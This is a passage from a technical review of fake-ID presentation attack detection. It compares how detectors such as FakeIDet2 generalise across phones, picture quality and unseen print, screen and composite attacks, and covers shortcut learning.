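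Training with the same phones did not help against screen attacks either. The team captured these attacks with two phones from the first collection, and neither collection contained any screens. The standard networks accepted at least 94% of the screen images whichever collection they had trained on. The reference method accepted 2.38% to 7.74% after training with the same phones, and 0.60% to 2.38% after training with different ones. The team attributes the lower rates with different phones to the second collection's better printer, whose copies resembled the high-quality screen images that caused the errors.

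A new type of document increased the reference method's errors more than new devices did. On certificates, ResNet50 rejected 50% of genuine images from devices used in training and 70% from new devices. After the team retrained it with 18 certificate images, the 70% fell to about 11%.

### Phone tests on fingers, receipts and faces

Experiments that change only the phone are rare, so the closest recent comparison uses finger photos instead of IDs. In *ColFigPhotoAttnNet*, Vurity, Marasco and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on photos from one phone and tested them on photos from another. The attacks were pictures of fingers, either printed or shown on a screen. The table gives BPCER20 in percent for the detector they designed.

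| Training phone | Tested on Google Pixel 3 | Tested on iPhone 13 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 3 | 20.24 | 37.96 |
| iPhone 13 Pro | 65.78 | 12.78 |

Rejections of genuine fingers roughly tripled, whichever phone was missing from training. Unlike the FakeIDet2 test, this one gives separate results for the unseen phone. But the Pixel and iPhone pictures come from different databases of about a hundred people each, so the people and the attacks changed along with the camera.

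Vurity and colleagues found much smaller errors when they trained on one of two older phones, a Nokia and a OnePlus, and tested on the other. BPCER20 was 3.09% in one direction and 11.22% in the other, compared with 79% to 94% for transfer between either of these phones and the newer ones. They concluded that newer cameras make generalisation harder. Another possible explanation is that the network may have learned to recognise the iPhone 5, which took the genuine pictures in both older sets, while the Nokia or the OnePlus took only the attacks. Recognising the iPhone 5 would not help on the newer databases, where a single phone took both the genuine pictures and the attacks.

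The loss on new equipment also depends on the network. Vinogradov (2026), in *Receipt Replay OOD*, trained three screen-attack detectors on DLC-2021 and tested them on shop receipts, with other phones and laptops. Measured by area under the ROC curve, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation, a network trained from scratch fell from 89.5 to 47.75, while one built on DINOv2 fell only from 87.12 to 82.17. The test changed both the phones and the type of document, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the cameras.

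The US Department of Homeland Security tested twelve commercial document checkers on 1,000 official state-issued cards and 1,000 fakes. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, performance varied with the phone and with the state that issued the card. The department has not released the detailed results.

How difficult a phone is depends on the product, at least in face checks. In the test by Howard and colleagues, volunteers also took selfies in good light with an app that captured the picture automatically. One product rejected 21% of genuine users on the Samsung and 5% on the iPhone, while another rejected 16% on the Samsung and 39% on the iPhone. The app cropped faces differently on the iPhone, so the camera may not be the only cause of these differences.

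## How does image quality affect transfer between devices?

Poor pictures may lack the traces that a detector needs to learn in training or find in testing. Poor training pictures could explain why errors rose when Muñoz-Haro and colleagues left the iPhone 15 out of training, but their experiment does not establish that. There is more evidence about test pictures. Shrinking them can make altered text almost undetectable, while discarding the blurriest ones helps only a little.

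### Why a better camera might help in training

Muñoz-Haro and colleagues call their explanation "our intuition". They think the iPhone records finer detail than the other two phones, so FakeIDet2 can learn subtle traces such as moiré on screens and the ink droplets of their inkjet printer. They also think AdaFace, the training objective, makes better use of these pictures because it sets larger margins between classes when image quality is high.

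The phones' specifications make the first idea plausible. All three save pictures of the same size, but the iPhone has the largest sensor. Judging by its pixel size and lens opening, each pixel of its saved picture collects about 2.8 times as much light as on the Xiaomi and 9 times as much as on the Redmi at the same exposure time. More light means less noise, so faint dots are more likely to survive the phone's noise reduction.

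### How AdaFace sets its margin

*AdaFace* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2022) presents a method designed for face recognition, where some training pictures are too blurred to identify anyone. A network trained to fit those pictures closely may learn clothing colour or resolution instead of faces. AdaFace therefore gives difficult pictures more weight when their quality appears high and less when it appears low.

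FakeIDet2 applies this to the small squares cut from each card. A square's embedding can be pictured as an arrow, and training also learns one arrow for each of the four classes (genuine, print, screen and composite). The score for the correct class is

score = *s* × [cos(θ − *mq*) − *m*(1 + *q*)]

Here θ is the angle between the square's arrow and the arrow of its correct class, *m* is the basic margin, *q* is the estimated image quality, and *s* is a scaling factor. Muñoz-Haro and colleagues use *m* = 0.4 and *s* = 64. Each wrong class gets the simpler score *s* × cos(angle to that class), with no margin. The loss is then

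loss = −log(e^(correct score) / sum of e^(score) over all classes)

AdaFace has no separate program for judging quality. It uses the length of the embedding arrow instead:

*q* = *h* × (length − average length) / standard deviation of lengths

AdaFace computes the average and standard deviation from recent batches of training data and limits *q* to the range from −1 to 1. Kim and colleagues set *h* to 0.33, so a picture reaches *q* = 1 only if its arrow is at least about three standard deviations longer than average.

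Suppose a square lies 30° from its correct class and 60° from the nearest wrong one. The cosines are 0.87 and 0.50, so without a margin the square is clearly classified correctly. The margin changes only the cosine for the correct class.

| Estimated quality *q* | Cosine for correct class after margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (three standard deviations above average) | 0.19 | 19.7 |
| 0.33 (one above) | 0.39 | 6.9 |
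| 0 (average) | 0.47 | 2.3 |
| −0.33 (one below) | 0.52 | 0.2 |
| −1 (three below) | 0.60 | 0.001 |

The margin is 0.87 − 0.19 = 0.68 for the highest-quality square and 0.87 − 0.60 = 0.27 for the lowest. After the margin is subtracted, the low-quality square's score for its own class is still higher than the 0.50 for the wrong class, so training barely adjusts it. The high-quality square now appears badly misclassified, so training keeps pushing it towards its own class.

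Quality also changes how strongly training pulls a square that really is misplaced toward its correct class. The angular part of the formula multiplies the pull by sin(θ − *mq*) / sin θ. For a square 120° from its correct class, this factor is 1.15 at *q* = 1 and 0.70 at *q* = −1.

### Does the margin explain the iPhone result?

Muñoz-Haro and colleagues suggest that when most training pictures are of low quality, the margins may be too small to separate the classes. The formula doesn't quite support this, because *q* compares each picture with the others in training. Suppose the average arrow lengths were 22 for the iPhone, 20 for the Xiaomi and 18 for the Redmi (invented numbers). With all three phones, the overall average is 20 and a typical Xiaomi square has *q* = 0. Without the iPhone, the average falls to 19, so the same square is above average and gets a larger margin. The Redmi's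 margins grow too. Training does lose the detail in the iPhone pictures and the chance to apply large margins to it.

Arrow length is also an imperfect measure of quality. On 1,534 face pictures, Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between arrow length and a standard quality score. Squares from a card differ in content as well as quality, so a sharp picture of blank plastic might produce a shorter arrow than a blurred picture of text.

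With all three phones in training, AdaFace had an EER of 2.01%, against 3.66% for CosFace, a similar objective whose margin ignores image quality. On a test set of about 200 pictures, that is a difference of roughly three pictures. When the team gave the classes fixed weights, AdaFace did worse than CosFace, at 6.31% against 4.32%. Repeating the leave-one-phone-out test with CosFace would show whether the adaptive margin contributed to the iPhone result. If errors rose just as much, the margin would not be the main cause.

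### Other explanations

The iPhone may process its pictures differently from the two Android phones. If so, the detector fails because the iPhone's sharpening, colours and noise are unfamiliar, and another phone with unusual processing could cause the same failure even if its camera were poor. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) supports this possibility with an older experiment on general image classifiers. When different phones photographed the same objects under the same conditions, 14% to 17% of predictions were unstable. Differences in image processing could account for about 14% and differences in compression for 5% to 10%, while operating systems and processors had very little effect.

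In finger-photo tests by Vurity and colleagues, a detector trained on iPhone 13 Pro photos performed poorly on Pixel 3 photos. This also suggests that training on photos from a good camera is not enough for a detector to work well on other phones.

A smaller training set is a weak explanation, because leaving out either of the other phones did little harm. It is harder to rule out chance, because there were so few test cards and only one training run for each combination of phones.

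### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The easiest way to find out why the detector trained without the iPhone makes more errors is to compare its error rates on each phone, which requires no new photographs. If it never learned to recognise fine traces, it should also do worse on Xiaomi and Redmi pictures that contain them. If the iPhone's processing is merely unfamiliar, the extra errors should be confined to iPhone pictures.

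Two further experiments would change the training pictures and then test on ordinary iPhone pictures.

| Training pictures | Expected result if fine detail matters | Expected result if familiar processing matters |
|---|---|---|
| Include iPhone pictures, but blur them and add noise until they match the Redmi's | Errors stay high | Errors fall |
| Replace the iPhone with a high-end phone from another maker | Errors fall | Errors stay high |

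The degraded pictures would have to keep the iPhone's colours and tones. Blurring also removes some of the phone's sharpening, so a partial fall in errors would be hard to interpret. The team should train every version on the same number of pictures and repeat the training several times.

Muñoz-Haro and colleagues already have many of the pictures for a larger test. They photographed each card 15 times with each phone, so nine test cards would provide 135 genuine pictures per phone, instead of the roughly 17 in the original test. The larger test would give a more precise estimate of the error on each phone, but testing whether the result holds for cards in general would require more cards.

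Experiments on faces show that low-quality training pictures do not always make a model worse. Kim and colleagues randomly cropped, shrank and recoloured some of their training pictures. With the AdaFace training objective, the average score on low-quality test sets rose slightly, from 40.95 to 41.82, and the score on high-quality sets stayed about the same. With another objective, CurricularFace, both scores fell slightly. FakeIDet2's training also includes some random blurring and colour changes, but Muñoz-Haro and colleagues did not test how these changes affect transfer between phones.

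### New devices and compressed pictures

Li and colleagues tested new devices and lower picture quality, separately and together. They trained detectors on high-quality pictures from the first of Chen and colleagues' two student-card collections. They then tested the detectors on pictures from the second collection, which were taken with different devices, on JPEG-compressed copies of the first collection, and on compressed copies of the second.

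Their network has two branches. One looks for lost detail. It converts a greyscale picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of frequencies, where position (*i*, *j*) stands for a pattern that becomes finer as *i* and *j* increase. It then divides the grid into three bands:

- low: *i* + *j* < 10
- middle: 10 ≤ *i* + *j* < 20
- high: *i* + *j* ≥ 20

The network turns each of the three bands back into a picture and analyses the pictures together. The "high" band contains more than 99% of the grid, including patterns that repeat only about ten times across the picture, so it covers the edges of letters as well as fine texture.

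The other branch receives the ordinary colour picture and checks it for distorted colours. At three stages, a cross-attention step compares the branches and adds a weighted mix of each branch's features to the other's. The network then combines the results into one decision.

The table gives EERs in percent. ResNet50 is a standard network, and the reference method, by Chen and colleagues, compares a document with known examples.

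| Method | New devices | Compression | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 24.58 | 13.88 | 22.52 |
| Reference method | 17.59 | 15.52 | 34.87 |
| Frequency branch alone | 15.33 | 9.02 | 21.19 |
| Both branches | 13.29 | 1.65 | 13.50 |

New devices hurt the full network's performance much more than compression did, and compressing the images from new devices made almost no further difference. Colour information improved performance in all three tests. Some standard networks also performed well on compressed images. DenseNet201, for example, had an equal error rate (EER) of 2.84%.

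The reference method's 17.59% is far above the 1.30% to 3.40% that Chen and colleagues reported for new devices in the same direction. A likely reason is that Li and colleagues trained and tested on different documents, while the earlier test probably used the same cards in both collections.

On compressed pictures, Li and colleagues' network had an EER of only 1.65%, but its two error rates averaged 9.23% at a fixed threshold. If the test had seven copies for each genuine picture, as the full collection does, this average and the network's accuracy of 97.36% imply that it rejected roughly 18% of genuine pictures but accepted only about 0.4% of copies. By the same calculation, DenseNet121, a standard network, rejected about 77% of genuine pictures despite an EER of 4.26%. Compression removes fine detail, and these networks had probably learned to treat missing detail as a sign of copying.

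The pattern was different on new devices, where the two-branch network seems to have accepted about 16% of copies and rejected 11% of genuine pictures. These figures come from the same calculation, using the second collection's eight copies per genuine picture. Better fakes may have contributed as well as different cameras, because the second collection includes copies from a high-end printer.

These results date from 2022 and come from student cards. When Das and colleagues retested the two-branch network on new cards in 2026, it had an EER of 52.14%, slightly worse than guessing.

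### Picture size and altered text

The size of the test picture greatly affects detection when a forger has changed only a few words. Vidit, Korshunov and colleagues tested this in *Detecting Text Manipulation in Images using Vision Language Models* (2025), using 786 genuine pictures from *FantasyID* and 786 versions with digitally altered text. The genuine pictures came from two phones and an office scanner.

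Two detectors were tested on smaller and larger versions of the same pictures. TruFor is a specialised network that looks for breaks in the noise left by the camera. GPT-4o is a general OpenAI model that newer models have since overtaken. The smaller versions measured 512 pixels on the longest side. For the larger versions, TruFor received most pictures at full size, while GPT-4o could use up to 768 pixels on the short side and 2,000 on the long side.

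If a standard card fills the picture, an image 512 pixels wide has about six pixels per millimetre, so a letter 2 mm high is 12 pixels tall. In GPT-4o's large setting, the same letter is about 28 pixels tall.

Vidit and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1. Because the test had equal numbers of genuine and altered pictures, we can also estimate APCER and BPCER from the F1 scores for the two classes.

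| Detector and picture size | Average F1 | Estimated APCER | Estimated BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor, small | 0.42 | 88% | 12% |
| TruFor, large | 0.71 | 25% | 32% |
| GPT-4o, small | 0.62 | 66% | 3% |
| GPT-4o, large | 0.85 | 8% | 22% |

TruFor did no better than guessing on the small pictures, flagging about 12% of both altered and genuine cards. With larger pictures, both detectors caught far more forgeries but also rejected more genuine cards. GPT-4o gained much less from the larger size on photographs of signs, book covers and other everyday text, where its average F1 rose from 0.84 to 0.86.

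Detectors can perform poorly even on full-size pictures. Qwen-VL, an open model that received the pictures at their original size, had an average F1 of 0.56, below GPT-4o's score on the small versions. *FantasyID* tested two detectors on full-size pictures and two on crops of 224 by 224 pixels. With thresholds set in advance to accept 10% of attacks, all four rejected close to half of the genuine cards in the test set, which included new card designs.

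Vidit and colleagues changed only the test pictures and did not retrain any model. A network trained on small pictures might learn to use larger signs of forgery, such as uneven spacing, although it could not recover letter edges that shrinking had removed. The forgeries were digital edits, so the figures do not apply directly to printed copies or IDs shown on screens.

Similar evidence for screens comes from general photographs. In *Scale Invariant Domain Generalization Image Recapture Detection*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2021) trained a detector on three collections at a time and tested it on the fourth. When they added shrunken pictures to the test, the average of the two error rates rose on three of the four collections, in one case from 10.03% to 22.20%, and fell slightly on the other, from 16.45% to 15.95%. Their training method was designed to make the detector less sensitive to scale.

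### Rejecting poor pictures before the check

A bank could also ask customers to retake poor photographs. Grote, Tapia and Rathgeb (2026), in *Image Quality Assessment of Identity Cards*, estimated how much this might help. They used three existing detectors and four image collections, two with official Chilean and Mexican cards and two with mock-ups. For each quality measure, they discarded the 5%, 10% or 15% of pictures that scored worst and recalculated the EER, averaging over thousands of combinations of attack types and collections.

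Discarding the least sharp 15% of pictures reduced the EER by 2.8% to 3.7% of its original value, depending on the detector. An EER of 20% would fall to about 19.3% or 19.4%. Discarding pictures with few or no dark pixels, identified by a measure of under-exposure, reduced the EER more, by 5.4% to 11.5%. Grote and colleagues suggest that dark pixels may indicate clearly readable text. Discarding the most compressed 15% reduced the EER by 1.5% for one detector and 0.8% for another, but increased it by 2.9% for the third.

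The small gains from removing poor pictures are consistent with the large effects of shrinking. Vidit and colleagues shrank every picture, while Grote and colleagues removed only the worst ones from collections in which many may already have been sharp enough. Poor pictures can also differ from good ones in country, card design or type of attack, so removing them changes more than the average quality. Photographing the same genuine and fake cards at several controlled levels of blur and compression would measure the effect of quality alone more clearly.

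## What happens when an attack type is missing from training?

A detector may catch an unfamiliar attack if it has learned the same traces from other fakes. Muñoz-Haro and colleagues tested this by training FakeIDet2 three more times, each time without one of its three attack types. When tested on the missing type, it still caught most prints, did poorly on screens and could not distinguish composites from genuine cards. The table gives the equal error rate (EER) on each type in percent.

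| Attack type | Missing from training | Included in training |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | 36.00 | 5.01 |
| Print | 6.77 | 4.89 |
| Composite | 50.96 | 16.29 |

The set-up was the same as in the phone tests, with 64-pixel squares, partly blacked-out training cards and fully visible test cards.

An EER of about 50% is no better than guessing. If the scores don't help distinguish genuine cards from fakes, a threshold that rejects 30% of genuine cards also rejects 30% of fakes and accepts the other 70%. The two error rates are equal only when the threshold rejects half of each group.

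The test set was small, apparently 50 genuine images, 50 screens, 53 prints and 48 composites. If those counts are right, the detector misjudged two prints when its training included prints and four when it did not, a difference that could easily be chance. When training left out screens, it misjudged 18 of the 50 (36%, with a 95% interval of 24% to 50%), so that increase is much harder to attribute to chance.

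### What the overall error hides

When composites were missing from training, the EER over all attacks was 28.24%. Two thirds of the fakes in the test were prints and screens, which the detector had been trained on, and this helps explain why the figure is so much lower than 50.96%. An EER of 28.24% is consistent with a threshold that rejects 14 of the 50 genuine images and accepts 43 of the 151 fakes. FakeIDet2 caught nearly every print and screen in this test (its errors on them were even lower than after training on all three types), so at least 42 of the 43 accepted fakes were probably composites. At that threshold, the detector would accept almost nine in ten composites and turn away more than a quarter of honest customers.

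When screens were left out of training, the overall EER was 19.93%, which is consistent with the detector rejecting 10 genuine images and accepting 30 fakes. By the same reasoning, it accepted at least half of the 50 screens as genuine.

### Why prints were never wholly new

Muñoz-Haro and colleagues made composites by cutting names, dates of birth and parts of the card number out of their own print attacks and laying the pieces on genuine cards. Even without any print attacks, the training data therefore still contained pieces of laminated paper made with the same scanner, inkjet printer and laminator as the prints. They suspect that FakeIDet2 learned from these pieces to recognise prints.

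The 6.77% error is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector would handle a truly unfamiliar print. A stricter test would leave both prints and composites out of training, or use prints from another printer on other paper. In the student-card experiments by Chen and colleagues, a standard network accepted half of the copies on a new type of paper, which suggests that the error could be much higher in such a test.

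Screen attacks had no such overlap. Neither prints nor composites involve a display, so without screen attacks, no training picture showed a display's pixel grid or colour fringes. FakeIDet2 still did better than chance on screen attacks, perhaps because they, like print attacks, show a copy of the whole card with some extra blur and altered colours. Chen and colleagues' standard networks, also trained without screen attacks, accepted almost all of them as genuine.

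When composites were missing from training, FakeIDet2 did no better than guessing on them, even though it had trained on whole printed cards made with the same ink and laminate as the pasted pieces. Unfamiliar ink is therefore probably not the cause of the failure.

### A few altered squares among hundreds

In FakeIDet2-db, a photograph of a composite yields only about 32 altered squares of 64 pixels, compared with about 890 squares for a whole genuine card.

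Suppose a detector cuts a card into 300 squares and scores each one from 0 for "genuine" to 1 for "attack". Genuine squares score 0.10 on average and fake ones 0.90. If the detector averages the squares, a printed copy scores 0.90 and a genuine card 0.10. A composite with 10 altered squares scores

(290 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.90) / 300 = 0.127

The altered squares raise the card's score by only 0.027. Lighting and wear also make average scores vary from one genuine card to another. If the standard deviation is 0.03 for genuine cards and for composites, the EER is about 33%, even though the detector scores the altered squares correctly.

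Using the highest score instead of the average can reject too many genuine cards. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine squares as fake, about 95% of genuine cards contain at least one flagged square and would be rejected. A better rule might reject only cards with seven or more flagged squares. If errors on different squares are independent, this rule rejects about 3% of genuine cards and catches nearly all composites, provided the detector flags nine in ten altered squares. Real errors tend to cluster, for example where light reflects off the card, so the right rule also depends on where the flagged squares are.

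The older detector averaged the scores for a card's individual squares. *FakeIDet* (Muñoz-Haro, Tolosana and colleagues, 2025) trained and tested it only on print and screen attacks. Averaging works well on these because the whole card is fake and mistakes on individual squares cancel out. With 128-pixel squares and DINOv2, the equal error rate (EER) was 13.81% for single squares and 0% for whole cards, although the test had only six genuine cards and six fakes.

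This strength became a weakness on the newer database, which includes composites. The table gives EERs in percent for detectors trained on fully visible cards.

| Detector | Screen | Print | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeIDet, average of 128-pixel squares | 7.10 | 0.00 | 54.08 |
| DINOv2 on the whole card | 21.85 | 11.35 | 24.68 |
| FakeIDet2, learned combination of 128-pixel squares | 1.23 | 0.12 | 2.09 |

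When given the whole card in one picture, DINOv2 did much better than FakeIDet on composites, but it lost fine detail and did worse on prints and screens.

FakeIDet2's learned combination worked well on all three types, but it needs suitable training examples. Without composites, every training card is either entirely genuine or entirely fake. Averaging the results for a card's squares separates those cards well, so training does little to make the network react to a few suspicious squares on an otherwise genuine card. This would explain why FakeIDet2 fell back to the level of FakeIDet. Muñoz-Haro and colleagues could check this by looking at how FakeIDet2's first stage classifies the pasted squares. If it labels them "print" and the card still passes, the combination is at fault.

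Privacy experiments with FakeIDet2 offer some further evidence. The detector was trained on cards with different amounts blacked out, but always tested on fully visible cards. The composites alter names, dates and numbers, so blacking these out removed much of the altered content from the training data.

| Training cards | Composite squares in the database | EER on composites |
|---|---|---|
| Fully visible | 7,931 | 7.17% |
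| Sensitive fields partly blacked out | 6,297 | 16.29% |
| Sensitive fields fully blacked out | 2,954 | 26.54% |
| Partly blacked out, no composites | 0 | 50.96% |

The detector did worse on composites the less altered content it saw in training. Blacking out fields also removed about half of the genuine squares, but between the first row and the third, the errors on prints and screens rose by less than five percentage points, while the error on composites rose by 19.

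### Chilean cards show the opposite order

In *Can Foundation Models Generalise the Presentation Attack Detection Capabilities on ID Cards?*, Tapia and Busch (2025) ran a larger leave-one-out test on a private collection of official Chilean cards. The collection has 5,852 genuine images, 7,528 prints, 5,305 screens and 22,262 composites, which they call "border" attacks because the pasted paper leaves visible edges. They left one attack type out of training, then tested the detector on that type and on 1,171 genuine images.

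Two experiments compared 14 pretrained networks as feature extractors, including versions of two foundation models, DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. The first experiment put a single trained output neuron on top of each network, and the second used a small additional layer. The table gives EERs in percent for three of the networks in the second experiment.

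| Missing attack | DINOv2, small version | CLIP, large version | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 4.13 | 11.52 | 11.70 |
| Print | 15.19 | 19.97 | 22.15 |
| Screen | 15.89 | 20.01 | 23.19 |

Composites were the easiest unseen attack here, although FakeIDet2 did very badly on them. They had the lowest error in 27 of the 28 comparisons (14 networks, two experiments each). The exception was the largest DINOv2, whose error on unseen composites rose from 4.33% with the single neuron to 23.73% with the extra layer. Prints and screens were about equally difficult.

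At a stricter threshold, set to stop 99% of attacks, the small DINOv2 would have to reject 70% of genuine cards when the attacks were unseen prints, 75% when they were unseen screens and 20% when they were composites.

The paper edges may explain much of the difference between the two studies. An edge around a pasted field is large, so it can survive shrinking better than halftone dots or a display's pixel grid. Tapia and Busch also gave their networks the whole card, which avoided having to combine hundreds of separate scores. Whole-card input cannot be the full explanation, because DINOv2 also received whole cards in the Spanish experiment and had an EER of 24.68% on composites that it had seen in training. The Spanish composites may have been harder to spot, and that experiment had far fewer training images.

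The mix of training attacks also differed between tests, because composites were by far the largest group in the Chilean collection. When Tapia and Busch left out prints, composites made up 81% of the remaining training attacks, so the network had comparatively few examples of a fully copied card. When they left out composites, it trained only on prints and screens, in more balanced numbers. Repeating the tests with equal numbers of each attack would show whether this imbalance made prints and screens seem harder to detect than they are.

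It is also unclear how much of each error came from leaving the attack out of training. With all three types in training, the small DINOv2 had an EER of 7.72% over all attacks, but there are no separate figures for prints and screens. Composites made up 63% of the attacks in that test. If composites were easy to detect, they would have kept the overall error low even if the network did poorly on prints and screens after training on both.

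### Digital edits in IDNet

Tapia and Busch repeated the test on cards from IDNet, a public collection of computer-generated documents. They used Finnish, Spanish and Slovak identity cards, with 17,940 images each of "genuine" cards and four kinds of digital edit. One edit swaps portraits between cards, another blends the portrait with a different person's face, a third copies a field from another card, and the "combined" type changes text, the portrait or both. The table gives the EER, in percent, when each edit was left out of training.

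| Missing edit | DINOv2, large version | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|
| Blended face | 5.91 | 10.81 |
| Swapped portrait | 11.73 | 16.54 |
| Copied field | 12.36 | 20.30 |
| Combined | 13.57 | 19.89 |

Blended faces were the easiest unseen edit for 13 of the 14 networks. IDNet contains no prints or screens, so we cannot tell from it which of the two orders is more typical. The training data also included similar edits to each one left out. When combined edits were missing, for example, the network still trained on swapped portraits and copied fields, so it had already learned that a small change can make a card fake.

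These errors do not measure the loss from a missing attack, because the networks did worse with all four edits in training. In that test, the large DINOv2 had an EER of 32.67% and ResNet101 had 31.05%. Tapia and Busch attribute this to IDNet's artificial genuine cards resembling the fakes, but the leave-one-out test used the same cards. Networks that they trained more fully on IDNet had EERs below 1%, so the edits leave traces that a network can learn. Something else must have differed between the experiments, and until it is known, only the ranking of the four edits is of much use.

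### Covered fields and imitation holograms

Physical occlusion also changes only part of a card. The forger hides information under a sticker, barcode or other overlay. Das and colleagues describe a detector for this attack, ADDNet, which separates the document's features from those of the covering object and can adapt to a new type of document from a few examples. That adaptation addresses unfamiliar documents more than unfamiliar attacks. A detector trained only on full copies could plausibly miss a sticker for the same reason that FakeIDet2 missed composites, but confirming this would require a leave-one-out test with occlusions.

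A study of holograms tested detectors on more kinds of unseen attack. A hologram changes colour as the card or the light moves, so the detector needs a video. For *Verification of Dynamic Holographic Behavior in Identity Documents*, Pouliquen, Chazalon and colleagues (2026) filmed 1,200 attacks and used them only for testing. They trained their detectors on an older collection, MIDV-Holo, which contains mock-up cards with a holographic layer and simple copies without one, but left out its replaced-photo attacks.

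The team's own detector, HoloVerif, takes the median colour of each pixel over the video as the fixed background and subtracts it from every frame. It keeps only the bright, strongly coloured changes, and a network checks whether they look like the genuine hologram. The card passes if enough frames do. For comparison, the team also tested an ordinary classifier, which classifies the unprocessed frames and can use any trace in them, including signs of printing. Both thresholds were fixed before the test. The table gives the average share of attacks that each detector accepted (APCER).

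| Attack | HoloVerif | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Simple copies, as in training | 4% | 11% |
| Replaced photo | 41% | 30% |
| Copies under moving or coloured light | 7% | 18% |
| Several copies shown in turn | 72% | 10% |
| Copies with added holographic material | 39% | 48% |

The replaced photo is a composite attack, and it is difficult to detect for a familiar reason. Part of the genuine hologram remains visible around the new photo, so much of what HoloVerif checks for is still present. An older method by the same team accepted only 8% of these attacks, and Pouliquen and colleagues do not yet know why. Each round of testing had only about 20 replaced-photo videos, and HoloVerif's result varied by around 20 percentage points between rounds.

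The swapped copies show most clearly that a detector's results depend on which traces it uses. HoloVerif treats one copy as the background, so the differences between the copies look like a changing hologram. The ordinary classifier had never seen this attack either, but each copy is a print much like those in its training data. It accepted 10% of the swapped copies, and 83% when the team gave it frames with the background removed, which took away most of the traces of printing.

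Neither detector performed well on fakes with added holographic material, which produces real changes of colour. The team did not have the original holographic layer, so the new collection contains no genuine cards. It therefore cannot be used to measure how many honest customers the detectors would reject at the same thresholds under the new filming conditions.

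## Why do detectors specialise in the attacks they have seen?

When Muñoz-Haro and colleagues left one type of attack out of training, FakeIDet2 got worse at detecting that type but seemed to get better at detecting the other two. The equal error rate (EER) on those two fell in all six comparisons. The table gives EERs in percent. Its last column estimates the total number of genuine and fake images the detector misjudged, given about 50 test images per class.

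| Left out of training | Tested on | All types in training | One type left out | Misjudged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | Print | 4.89 | 1.00 | 5, then 1 |
| Screen | Composite | 16.29 | 7.17 | 16, then 7 |
| Print | Screen | 5.01 | 3.05 | 5, then 3 |
| Print | Composite | 16.29 | 12.25 | 16, then 12 |
| Composite | Screen | 5.01 | 2.02 | 5, then 2 |
| Composite | Print | 4.89 | 0.00 | 5, then 0 |

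(The paper's text describes the fall from 5.01% to 2.02% as a result for prints, but its table lists both figures under screens.)

Muñoz-Haro and colleagues say that the detector seems to "specialize" in the attacks it trains on. They argue that data with fewer classes are simpler to model, so the detector gets better at the attacks that remain. Even a very simple detector can specialize in this way.

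### Two traces, two attacks

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a detector measures two traces in each picture, halftone dots (*x*) and display stripes (*y*). Both average 0 on genuine cards. Prints average 3 for dots and 0 for stripes, and screens the reverse. The measurements vary independently around these averages, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

A linear detector multiplies each trace by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. If it trains on genuine cards and prints alone, the best it can do is to ignore the stripes and use *x* as its score. The two error rates are equal at a threshold of 1.5, halfway between the averages. Writing Φ(*z*) for the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations, the EER on prints is

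Φ(−1.5) = 6.7%

The equal error rate (EER) on screens is 50%, because screens and genuine cards have the same distribution of dots. If the threshold stays at 1.5, the detector accepts 93% of screens as genuine.

Now add screens to the training data. The two attacks are mirror images of each other, so the best linear detector gives both traces the same weight:

score = (*x* + *y*) / √2

Dividing by √2 keeps the standard deviation at 1. Genuine cards still average 0, but prints and screens now average 3 / √2 = 2.12. The threshold halfway between these averages is 1.06, which gives an EER of Φ(−1.06) = 14.4% on each attack. The error on prints has more than doubled because the score now includes stripes, which vary at random and do not help detect prints. Training without screens would bring the error on prints back down to 6.7%, and the FakeIDet2 results follow the same pattern.

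A better detector would use whichever trace is larger. A genuine card then passes only if both traces are below the threshold *t*, and so does a print:

BPCER = 1 − Φ(*t*)²

APCER = Φ(*t* − 3) × Φ(*t*)

These are equal, at 9.0%, when *t* is about 1.69. That is much better than 14.4%, but worse than the 6.7% for the detector that only has to catch prints. Each extra trace the detector looks for makes a genuine card more likely to look suspicious by chance, so the threshold has to rise and a few more prints get through.

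The FakeIDet2 experiments compare three attack types with two. If a third attack has a trace of its own, the same calculations give these EERs in percent:

| Attack types in training | Weighted sum | Largest trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 19.3 | 10.6 |

A neural network can learn rules more flexible than a weighted sum. The first stage of FakeIDet2 also learns the three attack types as separate classes, so the right-hand column is probably the better guide. Going from three types to two lowers the error there by only about a seventh. FakeIDet2's errors fell by between a quarter and 100%, more than we would expect from this example.

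Real attacks can also share traces. The composites in FakeIDet2-db contain pieces of printed paper, so a detector that must catch composites needs to recognise ink anyway. Leaving out prints should therefore simplify its task less than leaving out screens. The error on composites did fall less without prints (to 12.25%) than without screens (to 7.17%), but the difference is about five images.

### Why training rewards a narrow rule

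The print detector in the example ignores stripes because nothing in its training data makes them useful. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a general property of networks that learn to tell classes apart. Training rewards any feature that separates the classes in the training data, and the network is not separately taught what a typical member of each class looks like. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) adds that networks tend to use easier features when these are enough to classify correctly.

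Geirhos and colleagues call a decision rule a shortcut if it works on new data of the same kind as the training data but fails on data of a different kind. As an example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, the number of white pixels or position, and a test with the same layout could not have shown which one it used. When the positions changed, the network did no better than guessing, so it had learned position.

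They also describe a network that appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, in some cases from a metal token visible in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others. A fake-ID detector that recognises the phone instead of the forgery makes the same kind of mistake.

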